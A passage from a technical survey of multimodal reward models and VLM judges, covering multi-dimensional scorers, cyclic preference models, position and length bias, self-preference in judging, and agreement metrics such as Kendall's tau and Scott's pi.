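A question about a chart and a request for medical advice call for different criteria. *Learning What Matters* describes VL-MDR, a scorer that has 21 dimensions, including object counting, spatial location, geometry and privacy, and uses three of them for each input. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the vision encoder and projector frozen and the language model fine-tuned.

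Three large open VLMs labeled 414,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets. For each question, they named the three most relevant dimensions, then compared the two responses on those dimensions and overall. The developers kept the 321,000 pairs for which all three models agreed with each other and with the original preference.

The scorer combines three small heads:

1. A relevance head reads the last token of the question and picks the three most relevant dimensions.
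2. A weighting head reads the same token and gives these three dimensions weights that add up to one.
3. A scoring head reads the last token of the response and gives it a score on every dimension.

The formulas for the last two steps are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{m_k e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad R=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k),$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the others, and $u_k$ is the output of the weighting head. Suppose a question selects location, counting and attributes, with $u = (1,0,0)$. The weights are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 (after the logistic function) gets 0.73, and one with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.68. With equal weights the second response would have won, by 0.73 to 0.63.

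Training fits all three heads and the language model together. The ranking loss is zero once the preferred response leads by 0.3, and it applies both to the labelled dimensions and to the total. To find out which parts help, the developers trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs:

| Version | Labels for each dimension's ranking | Selects dimensions by input | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
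| One score | No | No | 64.6% |
| 7 dimensions | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| 21 dimensions | No | Yes | 68.7% |
| 21 dimensions | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| 21 dimensions | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |

The full version beats the single score by 6.3 points. About two thirds of this gain appears without labels ranking the responses on each dimension. Those labels add 2.1 points, and selecting dimensions adds 1.0, or 13 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs. One training run per version is not enough to establish an effect this small. The developers found that selecting three dimensions worked better than selecting more, but their labels always list exactly three, so this result may reflect the labelling scheme.

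### Preferences that form a cycle

A weighted sum is still a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. People who weigh several qualities may have them. Suppose three images rank differently on each objective:

| | Alignment | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Image B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Image C | Worst | Middle | Best |

Someone who picks whichever image is better on more objectives chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

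The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed for text, can represent such a cycle. It gives each output a vector instead of a score. In the two-dimensional case, outputs with vectors $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ are compared by

$$s(A \succ B)=ad-bc, \qquad P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(s(A \succ B)\big).$$

Swapping the outputs changes the sign of $ad-bc$, so the two probabilities add up to one. $ad-bc$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Suppose A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by $\sin 120° = 0.87$, which is a probability of 0.70.

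The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every output has a vector of the form $(r,1)$, so that $ad-bc$ equals $r_A - r_B$. With more dimensions, the score is a sum of several such two-dimensional comparisons, which a gate can weight according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough dimensions can represent any consistent table of pairwise scores for a finite set of outputs. The backbone still processes each output only once. A model that processes both outputs together can also represent cycles, but it needs a pass for every pair.

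On a dataset of cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues constructed, their General Preference Model was almost perfect, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The advantage on ordinary images is small. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-Reward's alignment adapter both ways, accuracy on MJ-Bench was 66.1% with the General Preference Model and 65.2% with Bradley-Terry. Their training pairs came from ratings, and pairs derived from one set of ratings cannot form a cycle. The General Preference Model therefore had no cycles to learn from, and its gain of under one point probably has another cause.

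Without a scalar score, a rule that keeps the best candidate can fail because there may be no best candidate, as in the circular example. One can score each output by its average lead over a fixed set of others, but the result then depends on that set. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry is the more general choice when a method needs a reward for a single image.

Research on text models has continued in this direction. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of a preference that a scalar can express from the cyclic remainder. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator directly on the comparisons, which define a two-player zero-sum game.

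### Criteria stated at test time

All the designs above fix their objectives before training. To add one, someone has to collect labels and train again. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, instead put the criterion into the input. Their scorer reads a sentence stating what to look for, followed by the prompt and the output, and a head returns one number. With $c$ for the criterion, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

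$$P(A \succ B \mid c,x)=\sigma\big(r(c,x,A)-r(c,x,B)\big).$$

The same two images can have opposite labels under different criteria, so the scorer cannot fit the data by learning one general notion of quality. Like a GPT-4-class judge, the scorer accepts new criteria in plain language, but it still outputs a number from a head. The model is MiniCPM-o-2.6, with frozen image and audio encoders and a fine-tuned language model.

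Training used 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a criterion. For the second group, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one output in an existing pair, and three other models checked that the label followed from the criterion. For the test set, people wrote the criteria and three annotators labelled each pair. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid and then 15% because the annotators disagreed, which left 3,725 pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

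The pairs with criteria raised overall accuracy from 58.7% to 65.4%, with ties allowed. But the benefit varied widely by task:

| Task | Ordinary pairs only | With criterion pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies | 54.9% | 75.3% |
| Text replies about images | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| Generated images | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| Generated video | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Edited images | 53.7% | 59.0% |

There was no gain on generated images, although 17,000 of the added pairs concerned them. HPSv2, which has a single fixed notion of preference, did better on this task, at 63.9%. Some of the test images come from HPSv2's own dataset, which may have helped it. Even so, the result suggests that the scorer had not learned to apply a stated criterion to generated images, or that most of the criteria favoured the image people would have chosen anyway.

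A scorer of this kind also leaves the weighting problem unsolved, because the loss doesn't put scores for different criteria on a common scale. Scoring three criteria takes three passes, since the criterion comes first in the input and changes every hidden state after it.

### Whether separate scores explain a preference

A common argument for separate scores is that they make a scorer interpretable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response whose reward comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A user who sees this breakdown could detect and correct the length bias. The breakdown is informative only if each score measures the quality it is named after and each weight reflects how much that quality matters.

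VisionReward's published weights show how the second condition can fail:

| Question | Correlation with human preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt asks for? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Are the human hands perfect? | −0.015 | 0.072 |
| Does the image avoid being completely blurry? | 0.282 | 0.032 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0.000 |
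| Is the image completely safe? | 0.118 | 0.000 |

Avoiding coarse detail correlates with human preference far more strongly than perfect hands do, yet its question has a weight of zero because answers to different questions are correlated. If two questions always had the same answer, weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 2 and −1 would all produce the same scores, so the preference data could not determine which to use. Xu and colleagues got some negative weights, which would have penalised images for good qualities, so they reset these to zero during fitting. In the final list, 27 of 60 questions have a weight of zero. A zero may mean only that other questions already cover the same information.

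Four questions cover harmful content, and their weights add up to 0.027. If the formula uses VQAScore's probability directly, a lead of 0.012 in matching the prompt outweighs all four combined. The weights reflect which answers predicted choices in two datasets where safety rarely decided the choice, so they don't imply that safety is unimportant. A user who needs safe images should set those weights by hand, which is easy because the formula is linear.

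VL-MDR's dimension scores may not measure separate qualities. In its data, about 85% of the verdicts on single dimensions match the overall verdict, which *Learning What Matters* presents as a sign of reliable labels. But the same models judged the dimensions and the overall preference together, so they may have chosen one response overall and then marked it as better on every dimension. The 21 dimension scores would then all reflect the same overall judgement. The ablation is consistent with this, since most of the gain in accuracy did not require labels that tie each score to its dimension. Including a dimension also does not guarantee accuracy on it. Three of the 21 dimensions concern safety and ethics, yet VL-MDR scored 51.2% on the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, though response length can distort results there.

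ArmoRM and VisionReward learn the objective scores first and keep them fixed while fitting the weights, so the preference pairs cannot change what a score measures. VL-MDR trains everything together, so a dimension's score can drift from measuring that dimension towards predicting the overall label.

*reward-lens* (2026) measured the depth at which a reward model's score gap between the preferred and rejected replies reaches half its final size. In a Skywork reward model with a single score, this happened about 90% of the way through the layers for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, but the two models were also trained on different data. The variation between pairs also does not show that each objective score is accurate.

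A more direct check is to compare each objective score with human labels for that objective. Xu and colleagues did this for VisionReward's questions. The model agreed with annotators 99.7% of the time on whether an image was empty and 86.3% on whether the main subject was prominent, but only 25.8% on whether human hands were essentially correct.

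## How a large proprietary model acts as a judge

A judge takes its criteria from the prompt, and its verdict depends on how the evaluator words them, orders the outputs and asks for the answer.

### One judgement from start to finish

One item in Multimodal RewardBench pairs an image of a traffic light beside a road sign with the question of how many directions a waiting car could take when the light turns green. The response labeled correct gives three directions, matching the arrows on the sign, and the other gives two.

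Yasunaga and colleagues give the judge the image, the question and the two responses, labelled as the answers of assistants A and B. They ask it which assistant follows the instructions and answers the question better, and tell it to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge cannot declare a tie. It writes a short comparison and ends with A or B in double square brackets, so that a program can find the verdict.

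For pairs like this one, human annotators first decided whether each response contained a major visual, reasoning or knowledge error, and then compared the two. The judge's prompt has no such step, so some disagreements between judge and annotators may come from the difference in instructions. When Yasunaga and colleagues told the annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

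For *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a website where people asked questions about images and voted between two models' replies. They then used 500 of these questions as a benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o first writes its own answer, then checks both replies against it and corrects any mistakes. It assesses whether each reply is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and what each leaves out. It then picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

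Writing an answer first gives the judge something to check the replies against, but a judge that misreads the road sign and answers "two" may mark down the correct reply.

Allowing ties makes the task harder. In an earlier test, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4V predict users' votes. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.78 when it only had to choose between left and right, but 0.57 when it could also answer "tie" or "both bad".

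### Swapping the order

Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the two responses when they built the benchmark, and the judge sees each pair in one order only. Shuffling prevents a judge from scoring well by always choosing the first response, but it does not make individual verdicts reliable. If a judge recognises the better response in 60% of pairs and picks the first response in the other 40%, it will be right in about half of those, so its accuracy will be about 80%.

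Running each pair in both orders exposes these cases. In their GPT-4V study, Zhang and colleagues combined the two verdicts as follows:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Result |
|---|---|
| The same output twice | That output |
| One output and one tie | That output |
| Two ties | Tie |
| A different output each time | Tie |

Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing output A are $\Delta + b$ when A comes first and $\Delta - b$ when A comes second, where $\Delta$ is the judge's preference for A and $b$ is the effect of being shown first. The most likely verdicts in the two orders conflict whenever $|b| > |\Delta|$. For example, with $\Delta = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so the judge will probably choose A when A comes first and B when B comes first.

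Averaging the two log-odds would recover $\Delta$ exactly, but a written verdict shows only which output won. An evaluator with only that information can do little except call a tie.

### Verdicts, ratings and reference points

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs but gives neither a reusable score, so it has to compare a third output with both. Evaluators can avoid this by having the judge compare every output with a fixed reference or rate each output on its own.

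| Method | Calls for 12 outputs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, in both orders | 132 | A preference for each pair |
| Each output against one reference | 12, or 24 with swapping | A verdict relative to the reference |
| A rating of each output | 12 | A number for each output |

Lu and colleagues use the reply of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as the fixed reference. Against it, GPT-4o's 500 replies received 255 verdicts of "much better", 148 of "better", 14 ties, 72 of "worse" and 11 of "much worse". Counting these as 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1 gives

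$$\frac{255 + 74 - 36 - 11}{500} = 56.4\%,$$

which is the figure that Lu and colleagues publish as the model's reward. The average is a usable score for a model, but the individual verdicts are coarse. More than half of GPT-4o's replies received the same top verdict.

Ratings have a similar problem because a judge normally returns whole numbers. If a judge gives rating $r$ with probability $p_r$, two unrelated outputs tie with probability

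$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_r p_r^2.$$

If a judge gives ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20% of cases, two random outputs will tie 27.5% of the time. Outputs for the same prompt will probably tie more often, since they tend to be of similar quality.

A longer scale reduces ties without removing them, and it makes random variation more visible. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rate pixel art from 0 to 100, then had it rate 144 of the artworks three more times with identical inputs. These three ratings of each artwork had an average standard deviation of 1.9 points. From one pass to a later one, two artworks for the same task switched order in 9.7% of comparisons, and a tie appeared or disappeared in another 8.9%.

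When two artworks were at least 10 points apart, the order reversed in only 0.3% of comparisons. Averages over all 100 tasks were also stable, with a standard error of 0.15 to 0.27 points. One rating per output is therefore enough to rank models that differ by more than about a point, but picking the best of several good candidates for one prompt requires repeated ratings or a direct comparison.

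An evaluator can also show the judge a reference output before it rates anything. Hong and colleagues use an image from a general image generator, and tell the judge to treat it as an example of a visually strong result and not to reward resemblance to it. In reference-based rating, the judge usually checks whether an output matches the correct answer, but open-ended images have no single correct answer.

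### The GPT-4V study of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts and ratings soon after its release. For captions, they took 100 images with their original captions and wrote a false version of each caption by changing a detail such as a colour, number or place. GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts agreed with human judgements 95% of the time, and its ratings 86%. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 92% of pairs.

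Generated images were much harder for GPT-4V to judge. The researchers selected 70 pairs and marked the image that matched its prompt better, a choice that sometimes took an expert several minutes. GPT-4V rated each image out of 100, with 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity and 30 for the accuracy of the objects. Its pairwise verdicts agreed with people in 53% of cases, and its ratings agreed in 51%. Choosing at random among the two images and a tie would agree in 33%.

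The two methods agreed in only 41% of cases. With 70 pairs, that is less than one and a half standard errors above chance, so on these images the choice of method affected the result about as much as the images did. Swapping the order of the two images left only 51.5% of verdicts unchanged. The judge favoured the first image in 10.1% of pairs and the second in 9.1%, a difference of less than one pair. This looks like instability on close cases rather than a consistent preference for one position.

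GPT-4V was worst at detecting visual defects. Its relevance ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for the better images and 0.65 for the worse ones, but its visual clarity ratings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.32. It also lacked some of the knowledge the prompts required. When a prompt asked for the style of the painter Canaletto, it gave the less faithful image 35 of 40 points for relevance and the more faithful one 30, while people gave them 25 and 35.

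The study also had GPT-4V rate 30 edited images, and its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.43 for following the instruction and 0.39 for realism. On 50 restaurant and shop reviews with several photographs each, the correlation was 0.83. All the samples were small, and the false captions contained deliberate errors, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4V would have compared two good captions.

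### How PixelBench uses a current judge

*PixelBench*, by Hong and colleagues, tests language models that create or edit pixel art by writing programs. GPT-6 Astra judges each result at its highest reasoning setting, without seeing the competing artworks. The prompt contains the task, the canvas size, any colour limit and a rubric for the type of subject. The rubric for characters covers pose, silhouette and anatomy. The rubric for materials such as grass or stone covers whether the pattern continues across tile boundaries, and the judge sees the tile repeated in a two-by-two grid so that any seams show.

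Before presenting an artwork to the model, the researchers enlarge it to 512 pixels on its longer side, so each pixel of a 32 by 32 canvas becomes a 16 by 16 block. If a vision encoder cuts the image into patches, each patch could then lie inside a single block of colour. The researchers therefore add a transparent margin on the left and top to shift the blocks relative to the patches.

For editing tasks, the judge also receives the original picture. The rubric's criteria are whether the edit follows the instruction, leaves everything else unchanged and is well made. For every task, the judge outputs a single number with no explanation.

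Hong and colleagues fixed the prompt's wording using earlier artworks before testing the judge against ten raters with art backgrounds. A plain request for an overall score gave a rank correlation of 0.53 with the raters. Adding the margin, rubric and reference image together raised it only to 0.56.

### VisionQ: does the judge use the criterion?

A judge that takes its criteria in words should change its verdicts when the criteria change. *VisionQ* tests this with figures from computer vision papers, whose authors often show the outputs of several methods side by side and claim that one is best in some respect. Each of its 309 questions shows two to four of these outputs, labeled with letters, and asks which is best on a named criterion, such as sharpness or the completeness of a surface. The correct answer is the output the paper's authors claimed was best.

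The authors nearly always favour their own method, so the claims need an independent check. Two raters who did not know the methods answered 126 of the questions. On the 88 where both gave a choice, one rater picked the authors' winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, about twice as often as chance. The claims are therefore reasonable but far from certain.

The developers then changed one part of the input at a time. The table gives accuracy for four of the six judges in this experiment, and in the last column the share of questions on which a judge chose the same output in every order:

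| Judge | Criterion named | "Better overall" | Blank images | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 29.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 26.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 30.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| Chance | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 13.8% |

When asked only which output was better overall, the six judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. They may mostly choose the output that looks best and pay little attention to the criterion. Or the claimed winner may really be better in most respects, so that an overall judgement gives the same answer. *VisionQ* cannot distinguish these explanations, because its correct answer is always the authors' method or a variant of it. *VisionQ* proposes a better test, in which two criteria favour different outputs of the same comparison. Until someone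 runs that test, a judge's score under a heading such as "surface completeness" is weak evidence about surface completeness.

A judge may also lack information it needs to apply the criterion. Many questions are about how faithful an output is to an input image, but the standard question does not include that image. Adding the input images where they existed raised the accuracy of the five larger judges by 4.9 to 9.8 points, though one of these gains could be due to chance. The accuracy of the smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, fell by 8.8 points. In one comparison of 3D reconstructions, only two of the six judges picked the authors' winner without seeing the input, but all six picked it when they could see the input.

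### Position

Current judges still change their choices when the outputs are shown in a different order. As the table shows, even Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same output in every order on fewer than two thirds of the *VisionQ* questions. Average accuracy changed by only −1.6 to +3.7 points because reordering introduced about as many errors as it corrected, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal the inconsistency.

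Some judges also consistently favor the last option. GPT-5.3-codex chose it 38.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.3%, compared with the 30.0% expected from uniform guessing. The Gemma models showed no such bias on these questions, although they were at least as unstable.

This difference affects which remedy works. *VisionQ* tested PriDe, which estimates how much a model favours each position in general and corrects for it without extra calls. PriDe raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B by only 0.9 points on a larger set of questions, because the model had almost no general preference to correct. Averaging the log-probabilities of each output over all rotations of the options raised accuracy by 9.7 points.

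The simple model above explains the gap. Suppose the log-probability of an output is its appeal plus a bonus for its position, up to a constant that all the options share. Over a full set of rotations, the bonuses cancel because every output occupies every position once and so receives the same total bonus. This works even if the bonus differs from question to question, which a single general correction cannot handle. The method requires one call per rotation, an average of 2.8 per question, and access to the model's probabilities.

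Taking a vote over written answers was less successful, lowering accuracy for five of the six judges, most clearly for the two smallest. Part of the drop came from the developers counting tied votes as wrong. Prompts that tell the judge to ignore position, such as those of Yasunaga and colleagues, add no cost, but including the instruction doesn't show that the judge follows it.

### Length

One model in *WildVision* gives a hint of how strongly a judge may favour longer replies. Gemini Pro Vision wrote short replies, with 66 tokens on average against 120 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Users rated it slightly higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, at 1061 Elo points against 1044. On the Elo scale, that corresponds to an expected score of

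$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1044-1061)/400}} \approx 0.52$$

for Gemini Pro Vision in a direct contest. GPT-4o as judge gave it the equivalent of 0.35, counting a tie as half a win.

The gap is large, and it appeared even though the prompt lists conciseness as a merit. But it involves only one model, the Elo ratings come from contests with many opponents, and the benchmark uses only a sample of the users' questions. CogVLM, which also gives short replies, shows no clear sign of a special penalty. Measuring the effect of length properly would require changing the length of a reply while keeping its content the same.

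Lu and colleagues found that human voters also slightly favoured the longer reply when the difference in length was large.

### A model's own outputs

GPT-6 Astra both judges *PixelBench* and takes part in it, and it gave its own artworks the highest average rating, 83.8 against 78.5 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 5. Nine of the ten human raters also put GPT-6 Astra first, as did two other judges, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so its high rating of its own work is not clear evidence of favouritism.

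A smaller bias could still be present. Within each task, the judge ranked GPT-6 Astra's work 2.52 on average and the raters ranked it 3.34, so the judge placed it 0.82 places higher. The average difference between judge and raters over all twelve models was 0.52 places. However, the gap was larger for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the judge placed 1.04 places higher than the raters did. When raters disagree, their average ranks also move towards the middle, which makes any clear favourite of the judge look overrated.

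The other two judges show no obvious favouritism. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the three DeepSeek models seventh, tenth and eleventh, the same places the raters gave them. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself second, as did GPT-6 Astra when it judged Claude. Claude's largest disagreement with the raters was over Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it ranked eighth and they ranked second.

Self-preference may also be less likely to appear with pixel art, because the models produce the pictures through code and a judge may recognise its own style less easily in a picture than in its own prose. The *PixelBench* results therefore don't rule out self-preference when a judge compares written answers.

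### Inattention to the image

The judges in *VisionQ* use the images. When blank tiles replaced the outputs, every judge's accuracy fell to about chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 39.8 points. Showing the images from a different question had the same effect. Mirroring the outputs left the accuracy of three judges unchanged, which suggests that they were not recalling figures from papers they had seen in training.

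The outputs judged in these tests are images. When the outputs are written answers, a judge can compare their style, detail and plausibility without looking at the picture, as the text-only scorers described earlier did with great success. To rule this out, an evaluator has to repeat the judgement without the image and count how many verdicts change.

A judge that uses an image can still miss flaws in it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V gave a picture of a cat and two dogs full marks for clarity. Human evaluators took off five of the 30 points because the faces of the cat and one dog were unclear.

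### Training an open model to judge

*VisionQ* also shows how far training can correct a small judge. It fine-tunes Gemma-4-E4B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write one response than another without using a separate reward model. The judge still writes its verdict, but LoRA weights now adapt both its language model and its vision encoder.

Both responses in a training pair contain the same sentence of evidence from the paper and differ only in the letter of the chosen output, so the model cannot learn to prefer longer or better-written responses. The developers presented every question in all rotations of its options, so that the winning output appeared equally often in each position, and obtained 13,394 pairs from 2,687 questions.

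Training raised accuracy from 50.4% to 61.0% on 538 questions from papers that the model had not seen. Most of the improvement came from questions whose correct answer was not listed last. The last option was correct for 38.8% of the questions, but the base model chose it 50.7% of the time and the trained model 43.9%. Training without reordering the options added only 2.0 points of accuracy, compared with 7.3 points with one reordered copy of each question and 10.6 with all rotations, although more rotations also meant more training pairs.

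The trained model, VisionQ-Judge, scored 4.1 points below GPT-5.3-codex, a difference that could be due to chance. But it had not learned to use the criterion, since its accuracy did not drop when the question asked only which output was better overall. The training data could hardly have taught it to use the criterion, because no pair of outputs appears under two criteria with a different winner for each.

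### Reasons and verdicts

Unlike a head's score, a judge's explanation can show developers what a generator gets wrong, or that the judge has misread the picture. In the example of the cat and dogs, GPT-4V gave full marks on the grounds that the animals were well defined and no artefacts were visible. The explanation was consistent with the marks, but both were wrong, so such consistency isn't evidence that the judge examined the picture carefully.

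A judge's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Yasunaga and colleagues ask for the explanation first so that it can influence the judge's choice of letter, but this order does not guarantee that it will. The *VisionQ* results give reason to doubt that it does. If a judge picks the same output whether or not the question mentions surface completeness, an explanation that appeals to surface completeness probably does not give the real reason. This evidence is indirect because the judges in that experiment answered with only a letter.

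A more direct test of explanations could be to remove the verdict and ask someone else to infer it from the reasons. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* builds a similar check into training. A second, frozen VLM reads the judge's reasoning, and the judge receives more reward when the second model is then confident in the correct answer. This discourages reasoning that contradicts the rating. But reasoning can convince the second model even if it isn't what led the judge to its rating, so the method more reliably makes explanations consistent with ratings than accurate about how the judge reached them.

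A judge can also reason for longer before it answers, unlike a head, which scores in a single pass. *PixelBench* does not show how much this helps. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the raters more closely than the other two judges did, but it ran at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 5 at a low one, so its lead over Claude Opus 5 could come from the model, the extra reasoning, or both.

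## Agreement with human raters, measured and compared

Evaluators usually compare a head with a judge by counting how often each one picks the output that people preferred. The result depends on how they count ties, how much agreement would occur by chance, and how reliable the human labels are.

### Pair accuracy and ties

Suppose a scorer ranks 60 of 100 preference pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and gives both outputs the same score in the other 20. Its pair accuracy is 75% if the evaluator leaves out the ties, 60% if ties count as errors, and 70% if each tie earns half a point. Heads seldom produce exact ties, but judges that rate in whole numbers produce many, so the rule for ties can favour one kind of scorer.

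An evaluator can also create ties. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) counts a scorer as preferring one of two generated images only if their scores differ by more than a set margin. An early CLIP-based scorer reached 59.5% on the benchmark's alignment pairs without ties and 38.1% with them. If ties count as errors, about 36% of the pairs were ties, because 38.1/59.5 is 0.64. A smaller margin would have raised the 38.1% without changing any image's score.

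### Kendall's tau

When people rank more than two outputs, evaluators often use Kendall's tau, which compares two whole rankings. With $C$ for the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ for the number they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs. Suppose people rank four images A, B, C, D and a scorer ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings disagree on one of the six pairs, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The scorer's pair accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Without ties, tau is always twice the pair accuracy minus one.

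A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties. If a judge gives B and C the same rating and orders the other five pairs correctly, tau-b is $5/\sqrt{6\cdot 5} = 0.91$. If ties count as errors, the judge's pair accuracy is 83%.

Scores from Bradley-Terry training may have different zero points for different prompts, so tau should be computed within each prompt and then averaged.

Published correlations are easier to interpret when converted to pair accuracy. For *PixelBench*, Hong and colleagues calibrated GPT-6 Astra against ten human raters and reached a rank correlation of 0.56. If this is Kendall's tau without ties, it corresponds to a pair accuracy of 78%. If it is a Spearman correlation, which is usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same data, it corresponds to roughly 70%.

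### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often without either looking closely. If both call 90% of outputs correct at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa calculates $p_e$ from each rater's own rate of saying "correct", and Scott's pi calculates it from the average of the two rates.

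Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, report both raw agreement and Scott's pi. They gave three language models tools for making images, audio and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. Gemini 3 Flash graded each output against a written rubric, while people judged it correct or incorrect without the rubric. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8% of the outputs, and each called between 50 and 60% of them correct. With 55% for both,

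$$p_e = 0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505, \qquad \pi = \frac{0.708-0.505}{1-0.505} = 0.41.$$

Chance would already have produced agreement on about half the outputs, and the judge achieved 41% of the possible improvement over that.

| Output | Agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 |
| All | 70.8% | 0.41 |

Video has the highest agreement but a lower pi than audio. The two figures imply that chance agreement on video was about 63%, so the judge and the people each put roughly three quarters of the videos in a single category.

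The overall pi of 0.41 is also higher than the weighted average of the four separate values, 0.34. This happens when raters find some kinds of output mostly correct and others mostly incorrect. Part of the 0.41 therefore reflects agreement about which kinds of output tend to succeed, and is weak evidence of the judge's ability to tell a good image from a bad one.

Patel and colleagues measured correctness, which is narrower than preference. They examined a sample of the outputs that only the judge had accepted, and most were edits unfaithful to the original image or video, even though the judge had the original.

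Correcting for chance is simpler for preference pairs. If the evaluator shuffles the outputs and the scorer must choose one, chance agreement is 50% and the corrected value is twice the accuracy minus one, which equals Kendall's tau. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20, and 76% becomes 0.52.

### Who labelled the pairs

Four benchmarks provide most of the comparisons between heads and judges, but only some of their labels come from a person choosing between two outputs.

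| Benchmark | Where the labels come from | How the developers filtered the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | Experts for 2,421 pairs, existing answers for 2,790 | Dropped questions that were too easy or too hard, and pairs on which annotators disagreed |
| VL-RewardBench | Existing datasets and GPT-4o's drafts, with human checks | Kept mainly pairs that four small VLMs all misjudged |
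| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Three professional annotators | Dropped pairs on which nine judges nearly all agreed, and pairs on which annotators disagreed |
| MJ-Bench | Selection by a VLM or deliberate damage to an image | Had people verify the pairs |

For Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues hired specialists through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to judge correctness, general preference, knowledge and mathematics. The pairs on coding, safety and short questions about images reuse answers from existing datasets. In 300 of the 582 coding pairs, the preferred response is the original source code and the rejected response is a model's attempt to reproduce it, so a scorer could do well by recognising which response a model wrote.

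Only the 654 general preference pairs, 13% of the benchmark, test whether a scorer picks the response people prefer when both are correct or both are incorrect. Nearly all the rest test whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

To build *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) started from five preference datasets with labels from several sources, including website users, human annotators, GPT-4V and deliberately inserted errors. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o and two other proprietary models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o drafted the labels. Five graduate students then checked the labels and discarded pairs where the label was wrong, both responses were incorrect, or the two differed only in style.

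For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues had three annotators compare the two outputs of each pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. For the reasoning task, annotators instead judged responses one at a time. A preferred response needed a correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators found free of major errors. A rejected response had either a wrong answer or reasoning that all three found seriously flawed.

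Human annotators labelled the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues used model judges only to remove easy pairs before the annotators saw them, so Li and colleagues are mistaken in calling the pairs "judge-labelled".

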